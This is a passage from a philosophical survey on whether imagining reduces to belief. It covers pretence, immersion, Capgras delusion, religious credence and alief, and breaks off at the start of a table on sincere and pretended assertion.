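Langland-Hassan's explanation of why people cry at *Romeo and Juliet* is part of a larger attempt to show that there is no separate attitude of imagining. He takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske the idea that to understand something is to have a recipe for it, and that a recipe for cake can't list cake as an ingredient. Langland-Hassan accepts that people imagine, but his recipes for imagining contain only beliefs, judgements, desires, decisions and intentions.

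### Beliefs about games and stories

On this account, the simpler states that make up imagining vary from one occasion to the next. *On the Irreducibility of Attitudinal Imagining* (Chasid 2025) rejects the account but illustrates it with an example. Mary imagines that Bernie Sanders is the US president. If she is reading a novel in which he is president, her imagining is the judgement that he is president *in the novel*. At another time it might be a desire that he be elected, or a judgement that he could be. Regretting and suspecting may also consist of simpler states, but those states are much the same each time.

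One objection is that imaginings don't behave like beliefs. A hungry child doesn't eat the mud she imagines to be pie, and people can imagine at will what they can't believe at will. Langland-Hassan replies that the belief need not have the content we ascribe to the imagining. To imagine that the mud is a pie is to believe that it is a pie *in the game*, and this belief gives the child a reason to lift it to her mouth but no reason to swallow it. He explains the freedom of imagining similarly. Someone who can't decide to believe that a man is juggling pineapples in the room can still decide to think about what would happen if one were.

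The account also has to cover details that a story leaves open. Van Leeuwen imagined Magwitch with Robert De Niro's face but didn't believe that Magwitch has that face in the novel. Langland-Hassan treats such imaginings as decisions about how to fill a gap. This works well for Tom, who decides that his story will contain a burglar and from then on believes that it does. It works less well for Van Leeuwen, who presumably got the face from the film without deciding anything.

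### The tea party with beliefs alone

Langland-Hassan first defended the view for pretence, in *Pretense, Imagination, and Belief*. On this account, imagining that p is judging what would probably happen if p, based on general beliefs about how things go. Pretending that p is using these judgements to act in ways that would be appropriate if p. A child at Leslie's tea party could then reach her answer as follows.

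1. She wants to play, and decides to treat the bottle as if it had tea in it.
2. She believes that pouring liquid into a cup fills it. When she tips the bottle over the green cup and the red cup, she judges that both would now be full if there were tea in the bottle. She therefore believes that both are full in the game.
3. She sees the experimenter turn the green cup over. She believes that liquid falls out of an overturned cup, so she judges that in the game the green cup is now empty and the red one is still full.
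4. When he asks for the empty cup, she points to the green one, because she wants to keep playing and believes that this is the empty cup in the game.

The child believes throughout that both cups are really empty, which doesn't contradict her belief that the red cup is full in the game. Nichols and Stich explain quarantine by proposing that imagined contents are stored separately. Here the words "in the game" provide the quarantine instead, so all the child's representations can stay in her Belief Box.

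The account's main attraction is its simplicity. Nichols and Stich already hold that a pretender has conditional beliefs about what would be true if the premise were true, and that these beliefs and a desire produce her behaviour. Langland-Hassan argues that he can explain pretence with only some of the mechanisms they use. If he is right, the Possible World Box is redundant. He allows that the mind may contain redundant parts, and that evidence from people who have lost one ability but kept another could show this. Stich and Tarzia (2015), in *The pretense debate*, suspect that the theory will have trouble explaining why autistic people have difficulty both with pretence and with understanding other people's mental states, but leave that argument for another occasion.

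Langland-Hassan can do without a separate store for imaginings, but he still needs a way of selecting beliefs, so his theory is less of a simplification than it first appears. To judge what would happen if the cups were full, the child has to use her beliefs about liquids and ignore her belief that these cups are empty. In Nichols and Stich's theory, the UpDater makes this selection.

Judgements about what would *probably* happen also can't account for everything people imagine. If someone asks you to imagine that Bob was in New York yesterday and is in London today, you will usually conclude that he took a plane. But you may prefer to imagine that he got there by flapping his arms, which you don't think is at all probable. Langland-Hassan could call this another decision, while Nichols and Stich would assign it to their Script Elaborator.

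If Langland-Hassan is right, the single-code hypothesis is trivially true of imaginings that are beliefs, since all beliefs share a format with beliefs. But it also loses its most interesting prediction, that imagining something will affect a mechanism much as believing it would. If Ruth believes that there is a burglar in the basement, and Tom believes that there is one in his story, their beliefs have different contents, so there is no reason to expect them to have similar effects. When they do, a shared code can't explain why.

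### Chatting dice

Daydreams and absorption in fiction are harder to reduce than pretence, as Sinhababu also argues. Langland-Hassan suggests that someone who daydreams about driving a Mustang may be judging that driving one would ease his midlife crisis. Chasid replies that a person makes such a judgement while considering what to do about a midlife crisis, whereas a daydream can start unprompted. Many unprompted imaginings are also too strange to be judgements of this sort, such as imagining that the dice on the table are chatting to each other or that a week in Fiji lasts only five days.

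There is no game or story here for a belief to be about. Chasid thinks the best remaining option is to say that you judge it *possible* for dice to chat, but argues that your state has none of the usual marks of a judgement. You aren't worried about being mistaken, you have no evidence, you feel no need to reconsider your other beliefs, and you couldn't say what judgement you had made.

Some of these points are weaker than others. Judging that dice could conceivably chat doesn't conflict with believing that they never do, so we shouldn't expect the daydreamer to feel a conflict. Langland-Hassan also holds that people can't discover by introspection what their imaginings consist of. Chasid answers that people can normally report a judgement without introspection. But the daydreamer can report that she imagined the dice chatting, and Langland-Hassan could say that this is how people ordinarily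 report such judgements.

Chasid's argument about possibility is more convincing. Psychologists have found that children can judge flying pigs to be impossible, not just unlikely, yet a child who says this can easily imagine one. One could reply that she is judging a flying pig possible in the very thin sense that the idea contains no contradiction, but it is hard to believe that she is doing only that, or that she would enjoy it so much. Feelings raise the same difficulty. Imagining that gazing at three new moons in a row prevents cancer may cheer someone up for a moment, but judging this to be *logically possible* would not.

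Langland-Hassan's account also allows an imagining to be a desire. He applies this to Kendall Walton's example of Fred, a shoe salesman who imagines being rich and famous. The idea fits Fred, who presumably would like to be rich. It fits less well when someone imagines something about the number of days in a Fijian week, because few people have any wish about that.

### Watching the film again

In David Fincher's film *The Game*, Nicholas Van Orton appears to shoot his brother dead by mistake and is about to kill himself. The film then reveals that the brother is alive and that Van Orton was never going to die. Chasid considers a viewer watching it for the second time. She knows that nobody dies in the film, but she still imagines that Van Orton has killed his brother, and still feels dismay. Her imagining therefore can't be a belief about what is true in the film, because she believes that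 in the film he hasn't killed him.

A defender of the reduction could say that the viewer believes only that the film *presents* the brother as dead at this point. Chasid replies that this belief doesn't explain her dismay. On Langland-Hassan's theory, an emotion comes from a belief together with a desire, so she would have to want the film not to present the brother as dead in this scene. Cutting the scene would satisfy that desire, but the later discovery that he is alive is what relieves her. If she instead wants the film to reveal *at some stage* that he is alive, she should feel no dismay, because she already knows that it will.

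Langland-Hassan can appeal to his view that fiction has its own norms for emotional response, which call for dismay at this point in the film. Chasid objects that judgements of the form "according to X, p" don't normally cause feelings about p unless we are inclined to believe X. Norms for responding to fiction also couldn't explain why a stray thought about new moons is cheering.

This is the most serious objection to the reduction, though it is hard to reconcile with Langland-Hassan's best case. The viewer who imagines a happy ending for Romeo and Juliet still feels sad, which suggests that her feelings follow her beliefs about the story rather than her imaginings. The viewer of *The Game*, however, feels dismay despite her beliefs about the story. In both cases the feeling follows what the performance has just shown, and neither theory predicts this without further assumptions. Chasid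 thinks that imagining is a distinct attitude but allows that Langland-Hassan may be right about particular cases, such as pretending and reasoning about what would happen if something were true.

### Leslie's concept of pretending

Langland-Hassan thinks a child can pretend without any concept of a mental state, but Leslie thinks the child needs the concept of pretending. In *Pretense and Representation*, Leslie (1987) starts from a resemblance between the ways children pretend and the logic of sentences about mental states.

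- **One thing for another.** In 1987 the British prime minister was Mrs Thatcher. Even so, "Sarah-Jane believes that the prime minister lives at No. 10" could be true while "Sarah-Jane believes that Mrs Thatcher lives at No. 10" was false. Sentences about belief suspend the usual link between a word and what it refers to. So does a child who pretends that a banana is a telephone.
- **False properties.** "John believes that the cat is white" doesn't imply that the cat is white. Similarly, a child can pretend that her doll's clean face is dirty.
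- **Missing objects.** "Jacqueline believes that the king of France is bald" doesn't imply that France has a king, and a child can pretend that there is a spoon where there is none.

Leslie concluded that the same kind of mental representation underlies both. It relates three things: an agent, a *decoupled* expression, which is a copy of an ordinary representation cut off from its usual effects, and an ordinary representation of something in view. When a mother talks into a banana, her child represents the scene roughly like this:

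PRETEND (Mother, "it is a telephone", this banana)

The quotation marks show that the middle part is decoupled. The last part anchors the pretence to a real thing, so the child knows which object is the pretend telephone. If the child picks up the banana herself, she puts *I* in place of *Mother*.

Leslie describes three mechanisms that build these representations. One copies an ordinary representation into the quotation marks, another changes the copy by drawing on what the child knows, and the third anchors the result to the scene. If the child thinks, "this empty cup contains tea", the word "empty" only picks out the cup, so she isn't pretending that the cup is both empty and full. She can also use her ordinary knowledge of liquids to draw conclusions from this thought. According to Leslie, anything she infers from a decoupled representation is decoupled too, so if she tips the cup over,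 the table becomes wet only within the pretence.

On this theory, the single-code hypothesis is true and has some substance. Leslie holds that "a single code will suffice", with two additions, the quotation marks and the concept PRETEND. The part inside the quotation marks can have the same content as a belief, and the same rules of inference apply to it. But the child's whole thought is about someone pretending, so it differs in content from the belief that the cup contains tea. Stich and Tarzia read Leslie as placing this whole thought in the Belief Box, with only the part inside the quotation marks kept separate. Leslie therefore disagrees with Nichols and Stich more about whether a child must think of her pretending *as* pretending than about how her mind stores what she pretends.

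### How children recognise pretence

The main argument that young children have the concept of pretending is that they understand other people's pretence as soon as they can pretend themselves. Friedman and Leslie (2007) report in *The conceptual underpinnings of pretense* that both abilities appear between about 18 and 24 months, and that some children pass very simple tests of recognition at 15 or 16 months. Having a mental state doesn't usually enable someone to recognise it in others. For example, an infant can remember things without being able to tell that someone else is remembering. So if children could pretend without the concept of pretending, it would be surprising that they never go through a stage of pretending without understanding other people's pretence.

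Nichols and Stich proposed that, to recognise pretence, a child needs only a thought about behaviour, such as that her mother's behaviour would be appropriate if the banana were a telephone. Friedman and Leslie argue that this description fits far too much behaviour that isn't pretence. A mother who mistakes a wax candle for an apple and tries to bite it behaves in a way that would be appropriate if it were an apple, but she isn't pretending. Nor is she pretending when she draws with charcoal, though she behaves as she would if it were a crayon. Since almost anything resembles something else, a child who relied on this description would see pretence everywhere. She might also conclude that people ought to talk into bananas, just as she learns from watching her mother that people draw with charcoal.

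The description also leaves out obvious cases of pretence. Suppose Sally pretends that a pencil is a car by pushing it across the table and saying "vroom, vroom". If the pencil were a car, the appropriate thing would be to open the door and get in. One could widen the description to include making the pencil move as a car would, but then a mother who threw a ball would count as pretending that it was an aeroplane. The noise is harder to cover, because Sally makes it and the pencil doesn't. To understand the game, another child has to realise that Sally is pretending that the noise comes from the car.

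Adults usually signal pretence with smiles, knowing looks and exaggerated gestures. Friedman and Leslie point out that these signals make the behaviour less appropriate to the imagined situation, since people don't usually wink while making a real telephone call. They also reject a version of the theory on which the child recognises an *intention* to act as if something were so, because a man who puts up an umbrella in the rain intends to act as if it is raining but isn't pretending.

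Stich and Tarzia accept that these objections defeat the original proposal, which Stich had helped to write. They propose instead that pretence is a game, an idea they partly credit to Langland-Hassan. They compare it to a game in which players watch a video and copy it with whatever is in the room. If the video shows Fred Astaire dancing in a top hat, a player might shuffle about with a paper hat and a broom handle. The copy need only resemble the video in ways that people notice. In pretence, the Possible World Box takes the place of the video, and the player tries to bring about events like the ones it describes.

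An onlooker can't see into the player's Possible World Box, so she has to guess the premise. Suppose Daddy says, in an odd, loud voice, "Oh, I am so sleepy!" and gives a huge yawn. The child infers from the voice and the yawn that a game is under way, and they also suggest what it is about. She tries out the premise that Daddy is very sleepy, finds that his behavior resembles what would happen if he were, and perhaps fetches him a blanket. She need not think about his mental states. The mother who bites the candle gives no such signals, so the child doesn't take her to be pretending. Sally's "vroom" matches the noisy car in the imagined scene.

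Stich and Tarzia then ask what the concept PRETEND explains. When a mother holds a banana to her ear and says hello to Daddy, her daughter answers him. If the mother had pointed the banana at her and said "Bang!", the girl would have responded differently. Friedman and Leslie say that the concept makes this possible, but don't explain how. They also have to insist that a child can have the concept while knowing very little about pretending, because in an experiment by Angeline Lillard most four-year-olds said that Moe, a troll who hopped but didn't know what kangaroos were, was pretending to be a kangaroo. Stich and Tarzia call it "concept magic" to suppose that just having a concept could explain so much. They add that Friedman himself argued in 2013 that pretending is not a mental state, because a person who sits quietly reading may be imagining juice in a cup but can't be pretending that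 there is any.

Stich and Tarzia better explain how a child works out what someone is pretending, but it is less clear that signals and similarity are enough for her to tell that the person is pretending at all. A father who shows his daughter how to brush her teeth may also smile, exaggerate and put on a special voice, and his movements may remind her of many things. She still has to recognise that he is teaching her and not playing. Leslie's theory labels this distinction but does not explain how she draws it. The dispute does not affect the single-code hypothesis, because both sides keep pretended contents separate from beliefs and let the child reason about those contents in the ordinary way.

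### Imagery or a process in place of an attitude

Other philosophers doubt that "imagination" names anything a science of the mind should try to explain. Nanay, in *Against imagination*, objects that philosophers took the word from everyday language and assumed that it matched a basic part of the mind. He compares it to "lily", a useful word that doesn't correspond to any group recognised by biologists. His objection isn't that there are many kinds of imagining, which Stein (2024), in *Taking the heterogeneity (and unity) of imagination seriously*, describes as a commonplace. A good scientific category can include very varied things, as "mammal" does.

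Nanay proposes to use mental imagery instead, which he defines as perceptual representation that sensory input doesn't directly trigger. Such imagery can be involuntary, like a tune stuck in someone's head, and even unconscious. In his view, imagining *seeing* the Eiffel Tower is using conscious imagery voluntarily. Imagining *that* Paris is the capital of Italy is supposing that it is and elaborating the supposition with imagery, such as the taste of good coffee in a Parisian café. He argues that the elaboration can't consist only of further propositions, because then deriving a contradiction from a supposition in a proof would count as imagining.

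Nanay's evidence that imagining always involves imagery comes from research on language. Hearing a description produces activity in early sensory areas of the brain, and verbal labels affect, in less than a tenth of a second, how people recognise shapes. People also remember concrete words more easily than abstract ones, and one long-standing theory attributes this to the images that concrete words call up.

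These findings may show that imagery accompanies thinking in words, but they apply to belief as much as to imagining. If the sentence "There is a burglar in the basement" calls up an image, it will do so for both Ruth and Tom. Nanay says that imagery merely accompanies supposition, so he needs a further reason to think that it is part of imagining. He answers that imagery explains why imagining stirs feelings and why some people are better at it than others.

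The single-code hypothesis is that beliefs and imaginings share a format. Nanay thinks it is badly posed because he doubts that either "belief" or "imagining" picks out a basic kind of mental state. He also thinks language-like and image-like representations are too closely intertwined for us to safely assume a single format. One could still ask a similar question without using either word, such as whether the representations that guide Ruth to the phone have the same format as those Tom uses for his story.

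In *Imagination as a process* (2023), Nick Wiltsher treats imagination as a process, not a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related idea from Van Leeuwen, *constructive imagining*, which is the process of generating a mental representation. One example is piecing together an image of King's College on fire, which takes time. Tom's evening of storytelling also fits well. He recalls the layout of the basement, decides that the burglar has a torch, pictures the beam on the boiler and works out where the man would hide.

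A process of this kind has no format of its own, so the single-code hypothesis makes sense as a claim about the representations that the process uses and produces, but not as a claim about the process itself. Some of these representations may be beliefs. For example, Ruth, waiting for the police, could work out where the burglar is hiding by nearly the same steps as Tom, and she would believe the result.

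## States that seem to lie between imagining and believing

Tom may get so caught up in his story that he jumps when a floorboard creaks. For a moment he reacts much as Ruth would, although he still doesn't call the police. Some philosophers think imagining and believing are two ends of a scale, with states in between that have some of the causes and effects of each. Others think states like Tom's are beliefs, imaginings or combinations of the two.

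### Immersion

In *Belief and Desire in Imagination and Immersion* (2013), Susanna Schellenberg argues that only a continuum between imagining and believing can fully explain *imaginative immersion*. In this state, a person no longer consciously thinks about the fact that she is imagining. The main examples are method actors and children engrossed in make-believe. Someone who begins by imagining that she is a talented wizard may, as she becomes immersed, come close to believing it. Her state seamlessly loses some of the effects typical of imagining and gains some that are typical of belief.

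Schellenberg compares this continuum to the colours between yellow and red. Some shades are clearly yellow or clearly red, but others are hard to classify. Similarly, some states are "pure" imaginings or "pure" beliefs, with no trace of the other attitude. Tom's state at the start of the evening would be a pure imagining. In the box notation, Schellenberg puts both attitudes in a single box, but allows that one could instead add a third box for mixed states, or a whole row of boxes.

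This conclusion is in tension with Schellenberg's own view that pretenders act partly on beliefs about their surroundings. An immersed child who stretches out her arms to be a crocodile's jaws no longer consciously thinks of them as standing in for jaws, but she still believes they are arms. So it is less clear that she comes close to believing she is a crocodile.

Liao and Doggett (2014), in *The Imagination Box*, reply with the case of a mother whose daughter drags her into a game of cops and robbers. The mother is half-hearted at first but gradually becomes completely absorbed in being a cop. At the start she *believes that she is a mother pretending to be a cop*, and by the end she *imagines that she is a cop*. The content has changed along with the attitude, so a continuum of attitudes can't by itself explain why the transition is so smooth. Sinhababu adds that if the mother partly believed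 she was a cop, we might expect her to notice that the police department hadn't paid her and to phone about it, which she is very unlikely to do.

In *Imaginative Immersion, Regulation, and Doxastic Mediation*, Chasid objects that Liao and Doggett describe the wrong change. A theory of immersion should explain how a mother deeply immersed in imagining that she is a cop differs from one who imagines the same thing but is hardly immersed. The content is the same in both cases, so Liao and Doggett's point about content doesn't count against Schellenberg, though their evidence about how immersed people behave is more damaging.

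In the late 1990s, Jim Carrey played the comedian Andy Kaufman in *Man on the Moon*. According to his friend Bob Zmuda, Carrey was himself on only two of the 85 days of filming. On the others he was Kaufman or Kaufman's character Tony Clifton, and afterwards he sometimes woke up as Clifton. Yet Carrey kept track of the camera, which makes sense only for someone who knows he is acting in a film. Daniel Day-Lewis, playing a paralysed man in *My Left Foot*, demanded that people move him around the set but did not ask for help in the bathroom. The children who were surprised when an adult really bit into a playdough cookie had also kept track of what was real.

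Liao and Doggett also predict that the mother could easily say afterwards that she had been imagining. If her state had been like a shade between yellow and red, it should be just as hard to classify later. They don't test this prediction, and Zmuda's story about Carrey waking up as Clifton suggests that it may not hold for everyone. But an actor who wakes up confused about who he is could briefly have a false belief, which would not require a new kind of state.

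Kind, in *Why We Need Imagination*, makes a similar point about children pretending to be cats. They may meow when spoken to and paw at the door, but Kind doubts that they would lap up a bowl of cat food, and expects them to settle on the couch if their favourite video came on. She describes immersion as a kind of commitment to the game. She also argues that even if someone passed smoothly from imagining something to believing it, this would not require a continuum, just as a person can go from love to hate without ever being in a state that is partly each. The comparison is not decisive, since many people would say they have felt both at once, but that could mean having two attitudes rather than a single mixed one.

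If there is no continuum, immersion needs another explanation. In *Immersion is Attention / Becoming Immersed*, Liao (2017) explains it by attention. An immersed reader attends to events in the story, while a less immersed one notices the style and the plot structure. Chasid objects that two people can imagine the same fictional events and still be immersed to different degrees, so it is unclear what deeper attention to those events would be. Langland-Hassan identifies immersion in fiction with deep emotional engagement, but Chasid points out that a reader can be absorbed in an intriguing plot without being moved by it.

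Chasid's own explanation starts from the idea that imagining follows a rule, which is to imagine whatever the game or story presents as true. Beginners in a foreign language have to think about which word is the subject and which is the verb, but fluent speakers follow the grammar without thinking. In the same way, a boy new to Greg and Eric's game might see a stump and think, "That's a stump, so I should imagine a bear." Once he is immersed, he sees the stump and immediately imagines a bear. His imagining now responds to the game as directly as a belief responds to the world. Chasid still holds that it differs in kind from a belief, because it is about an imaginary world.

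Sinhababu explains the smoothness by treating imagining as similar to perception. The mother sees her daughter *as* a robber, and this immediately causes beliefs, such as the belief that catching her would be catching a robber in the game. A hungry person who sees food on her plate also forms a belief about how to get it without noticing any transition, yet nobody concludes from this that there must be states halfway between seeing and believing.

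Immersed people's feelings become more like a believer's, and they act with less deliberation. But they still respond to evidence about where they really are, and they act on it when something outside the game matters. These cases don't show that they hold what they imagine to the standard of truth. The mother can be vividly absorbed in being a cop without being at all inclined to think her imagining is mistaken if she isn't one. Immersion is therefore weak evidence for a continuum between imagining and believing.

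### Delusion

People with delusions sometimes stand by what they say outside any game of pretend. Sinhababu quotes a clinical report about Fred, a 59-year-old man who came home and asked his wife, Wilma, where Wilma was. When she answered, surprised, that she was right there, he firmly denied it. He said that he knew Wilma, his sons' mother, very well, and that she had probably gone out and would come back later. Fred had *Capgras delusion*, in which patients say that impostors have replaced their relatives, friends or even pets.

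Gregory Currie and his collaborators argue that delusions are imaginings that patients mistake for beliefs. Wilkinson (2013), in *Beyond Believing Badly*, lists three of Currie's reasons for denying that they are beliefs:

- Patients don't base their delusions on evidence.
- The delusions don't fully guide action and reasoning, and don't produce the emotions one would expect.
- Patients don't reconsider them when they meet contrary evidence.

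Fred's calm illustrates the second reason. A man who believed a stranger with his wife's face was in his house would normally be alarmed and want to know where his wife was. Imagining could explain Fred's behaviour, because people can imagine something without revising the beliefs that contradict it.

Philosophers who think that delusions are beliefs dispute these reasons. They say that patients do have evidence of a sort, because their experience of familiar people has become very strange. They also point out that Capgras delusion leads to violence against the supposed impostor in 18% of cases. The delusion can therefore have a powerful effect on action. The lack of violence in the other cases is not good evidence that those patients are only imagining, because a believer might have many reasons not to attack an impostor.

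Lisa Bortolotti argues that Currie's standards are too strict because they would also disqualify many ordinary states that we call beliefs. Wilkinson is willing to accept that healthy people often don't strictly believe what they profess, but thinks that some of Currie's standards concern only whether someone believes *well*. Similarly, a chess player who leaves her queen undefended makes a bad move, but one who moves a bishop like a rook doesn't make a chess move at all. For Wilkinson, a state's origins can make it a bad belief, but only lacking the right effects can stop it from being a belief. Some delusions may also lack those effects, so Currie could still be right about them.

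Ichino's and Helton's tests for belief depend on how a state responds to evidence, so they rule out a delusion that no evidence could lead the patient to revise. By the truth norm, the same delusion looks like a belief, because patients take themselves to be saying what is true. Whether Fred's delusion is a belief therefore depends on which of the usual features of belief one considers essential.

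Andy Egan concludes that delusions lie between belief and imagining, in a state he calls "bimagination". They lead patients to make sincere assertions and sometimes to attack people, as beliefs do, but like imaginings they have only limited effects on the rest of the patient's thinking. Someone who says that an impostor has replaced his wife usually doesn't develop a wider view of the world in which this makes sense. Egan sees no principled reason to rule out a whole spectrum of states between belief and imagining, though he expects them to be rare because they would harm the people who had them.

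Kind replies that ordinary beliefs and imaginings vary more in their effects than Egan's argument allows. A woman whose husband has just died may still switch off the alarm quickly to avoid waking him, or pour two glasses of wine at dinner. She clearly believes he is dead, but the belief hasn't yet affected all of her thinking. Imaginings can also have unusually wide effects. A child who imagines a monster in the closet may be terrified and insist on keeping the light on, even though she knows there is no monster.

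The comparison with bereavement explains how a belief can fail to guide someone's habits, but it is less helpful in explaining how a belief can persist against the evidence. The widow's belief is well supported and her old habits are slow to adjust to it, whereas Fred's conviction conflicts with what everyone tells him. A parent who refuses to believe that her child is a thief would be a closer comparison, although she wants her child to be innocent, and it isn't obvious that Fred wants his wife to be an impostor.

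Sinhababu thinks an emotional impairment explains Fred's delusion without positing a new kind of attitude. The explanation relies on work by the psychologist Hadyn Ellis and colleagues, who distinguish two pathways in face recognition, one that identifies whose face it is and one that produces a feeling of familiarity. Most people's skin conductance rises more when they look at familiar faces than at strangers' faces. In people with *prosopagnosia*, who can't say whose face they are looking at, it still rises for familiar faces. In one study, such patients picked out which of two faces they had seen before only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, but they preferred the face they had seen before 70% of the time. Patients with Capgras delusion, by contrast, can say whose face it looks like, but their skin conductance doesn't rise as it normally would.

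Fred's belief that Wilma is someone else is easier to understand if he recognises her features but has lost the usual feeling of familiarity. Sinhababu also uses this loss to explain why the delusion has such narrow effects. He compares it to waking up and finding that his whole body looked blue. He would probably come to believe that he was blue, and he might try to wash the colour off, but he would have no idea why it had happened, and most of his other beliefs would stay the same.

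This explains the content of the delusion better than either Currie or Egan does, since neither an imagining nor an in-between state would by itself lead someone to think of impostors. It doesn't fully explain why Fred accepts the thought. A person whose wife suddenly seemed unfamiliar could conclude that something was wrong with his brain, especially if his family and doctors told him so. The skin-conductance findings also don't show what attitude Fred takes, because a strange experience could cause an imagining as well as a belief. But they weaken the case for in-between states. Egan introduced these states to explain why the delusion doesn't behave like an ordinary belief, and a belief that arose from such an unusual experience might well behave unusually.

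### Religious conviction

Ichino treats some superstitions as imaginings, and Van Leeuwen makes a related claim about much of what people call religious belief. *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (Van Leeuwen 2014) distinguishes two attitudes. *Factual beliefs* guide people in every practical setting, provide the background for their other thinking and give way to contrary evidence. *Religious credences* typically do none of these things. Instead, people take them to bear on how one ought to act, elaborate them freely, and change them on the word of a special authority, such as a religious leader.

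The broadcaster WGBH (2014) describes two studies that Van Leeuwen uses. In one, the Vezo people of Madagascar were more inclined to say that parts of a person survive death when the question came up in connection with a ritual than when it was put in naturalistic terms. In the other, people who said that God was all-powerful and present everywhere did not think of God this way during imaginative storytelling. For example, they didn't treat God as able to be in more than one place at once. Van Leeuwen concludes that religious convictions are active mainly in religious settings, much as a child's imaginings guide her only during a game.

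Van Leeuwen developed the comparison with play in his 2023 book, *Religion as Make-Believe*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book holds that religious people usually know that a sacred object is also an ordinary one, such as a wafer or a doll, and can treat it as unimportant outside the ritual. The book also offers a reason why such attitudes might resist evidence. If evidence compelled everyone to accept that God is a trinity, accepting it would no longer distinguish members of the group from other people.

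In *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, the philosopher Neil Levy rejects the distinction. He surveys a large range of data and argues that whether a belief depends on context has little to do with whether its content is religious. In a summary of the article, Levy (2017) attributes the differences to *processing fluency*, or how easily the mind handles a proposition. Fluency depends partly on how hard the proposition is to imagine, how central it is to a person's other beliefs and how closely it is linked to her idea of herself. Factual claims can be very hard to imagine too. For example, people who have studied evolution at college don't necessarily use the theory whenever they think about nature.

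Levy's explanation fits the storytelling study well. It is hard to imagine someone who is everywhere at once, so people may fall back on a human-like God when they have to make up a story quickly, even if they believe God is not like that. The explanation fits the Vezo study less well, because death is familiar to everyone and central to how people think about their lives. But a ritual could bring some beliefs to mind more easily than others. Van Leeuwen (2017), in *Two paradigms for religious representation*, replied that Levy's theory conflicts with much research in the cognitive science of religion and misrepresents what a factual belief is.

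Levy later gave another explanation in *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* (2024), arguing that in many cases, though far from all, believers behave unexpectedly because of *what* they believe. Suppose a woman prays for her son's recovery and also takes him to hospital. The trip would be puzzling if she believed that God always heals people who pray, but not if she believes that God often works through doctors. Like Langland-Hassan's account of pretence, this explanation puts the difference in the content.

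Van Leeuwen also cites the words people use as evidence. English speakers more readily say that they *think* there is beer in the fridge but *believe* that God is a trinity. This could reflect the difference between beer and God rather than a difference between two attitudes. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025) addressed a similar problem in *Evidence for multiple kinds of belief in theory of mind*, which reports three studies with 1,843 adults in the United States. They compared beliefs that mainly track the truth with those that mainly do something else, such as signal a person's social position. Participants attributed the two kinds of belief in different circumstances and made different predictions about what the believer would value and do. These differences remained when the content of the belief and the believer's certainty were kept the same.

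The studies are good evidence that people *think of* some beliefs as being about more than truth, but as Vesga and colleagues acknowledge, they are only indirect evidence that believers have two attitudes. People could be wrong about how religious minds work, or could be describing one attitude that people hold for different reasons. To decide between Van Leeuwen and Levy, researchers would need to compare religious and non-religious claims that are equally easy to imagine and equally important to the people who accept them.

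For now, the case for a separate attitude is strongest where someone's conviction both resists evidence and stops guiding her when she leaves a religious setting. Wilkinson thinks that a belief cannot change merely because the practical setting does. A lawyer who treats her client as innocent in court may tell her husband at home that the client is guilty, but she believes this in both places. If a churchgoer could set her conviction aside on Monday as easily as the lawyer stops treating her client as innocent, it would be hard to call it a belief. But many religious people pray in private, give up food or money, and make serious decisions because of their convictions. Their attitude may guide their lives like a belief even if it responds to evidence like imagining.

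Some philosophers have recently given a similar account of conspiracy theories, concluding that many conspiracy theorists are telling stories or playing a game of make-believe. One reason is evidence, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people who endorse theories recommending extreme or violent action are not reliably more likely to take such action. But as with Capgras patients who never attack anyone, people may believe that violence is called for and still be too frightened or too decent to commit it. Evidence that some conspiracy theorists are drawn to these theories because they are entertaining fits the make-believe view better, though people can also believe claims they find entertaining.

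### Alief and the glass walkway

In March 2007, a glass walkway opened 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon, where visitors can see the drop through the glass. A reporter watched one woman grip the side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, not daring to move towards the middle. In *Alief and Belief* (2008), Gendler says that visitors who step onto the walkway must believe it is safe, since nobody with any doubt would go out there. She says they also have an *alief*, an automatic response made up of how things look, a feeling and an urge to act. On the walkway, these are the sight of a cliff edge, fear and a tendency to retreat.

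Gendler argues that more familiar states can't explain such behaviour. A visitor who was merely unsure about the glass would be taking a gamble, like someone playing Russian roulette. The visitor hasn't forgotten that the walkway is safe either, or she would do something much more dramatic than hesitate. Gendler once left her wallet at home in New Haven and had to borrow cash from a friend in Baltimore. While telling him that she didn't have her wallet, and consciously believing that it was at home, she searched her bag for it so that she could put the money away.

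The psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues gave participants a piece of good chocolate fudge to eat, then offered them two more pieces of the same fudge, one shaped like a disc and the other like dog faeces. Participants were very reluctant to eat the one shaped like faeces, although they knew that the ingredients were identical. Reminding them of this would presumably have made little difference, because they already believed it.

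An alief can therefore persist despite evidence that the person fully accepts. It influences her feelings and immediate movements, while her belief guides her wider behaviour, including her decision to step onto the walkway. If asked to bet, she would bet that the glass would hold. She also has no wish to defend her fear as correct, so the truth norm applies to her belief and not to her alief.

This doesn't put alief halfway between belief and imagining. The woman need not be imagining that she is about to fall, and she doesn't draw conclusions from her alief as a child does from the premise that her cup is full. Gendler thinks that other animals have aliefs too, and that aliefs develop earlier than other cognitive attitudes. If so, they are a different kind of state, and can accompany either a belief or an imagining.

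Gendler also applies the idea to Charles, the horror film viewer, who shrieks because he alieves that something dangerous is heading for him. This accounts for the shriek more easily than for a reader's pity for Anna Karenina, which depends on following her story over hundreds of pages. Schellenberg, too, separates automatic reactions from imagining. She argues that a viewer who recoils from a tiger leaping at her from the screen isn't responding to an imagining.

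Tom's jump at the creaking floorboard may be a reaction of this kind. Hours of thinking about burglars have made him tense, so a sudden noise startles him before he can consider what caused it. He could react the same way after an evening spent reading about real burglaries in another city, even though he would then have no imagining that could have become a half-belief.

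## Sincere assertion and pretended assertion

When Ruth tells the police, "There is a burglar in the basement," Tom may be reading the same sentence aloud from his story. Ruth is asserting that there is a burglar and Tom isn't, but someone who overheard only the words could not tell the difference. So believing and imagining have counterparts in speech, and speech is often the best evidence of what a person believes.

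### Five ways to say that there is a fire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as claiming that something is the case. An assertion is *sincere* if the speaker believes what she asserts. A sincere assertion that is false is an honest error. Marsili's *Lying and Insincerity* gives the usual definition of a lie as an explicit assertion of something the speaker believes to be false. In a *pretended assertion*, the speaker goes through the motions of asserting something without claiming that it is so. Suppose people in a hotel say, "There is a fire," in five situations.

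| Situation | Asserted? | Believed? | True? | Kind of utterance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guest smells smoke from a burning kitchen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sincere assertion |
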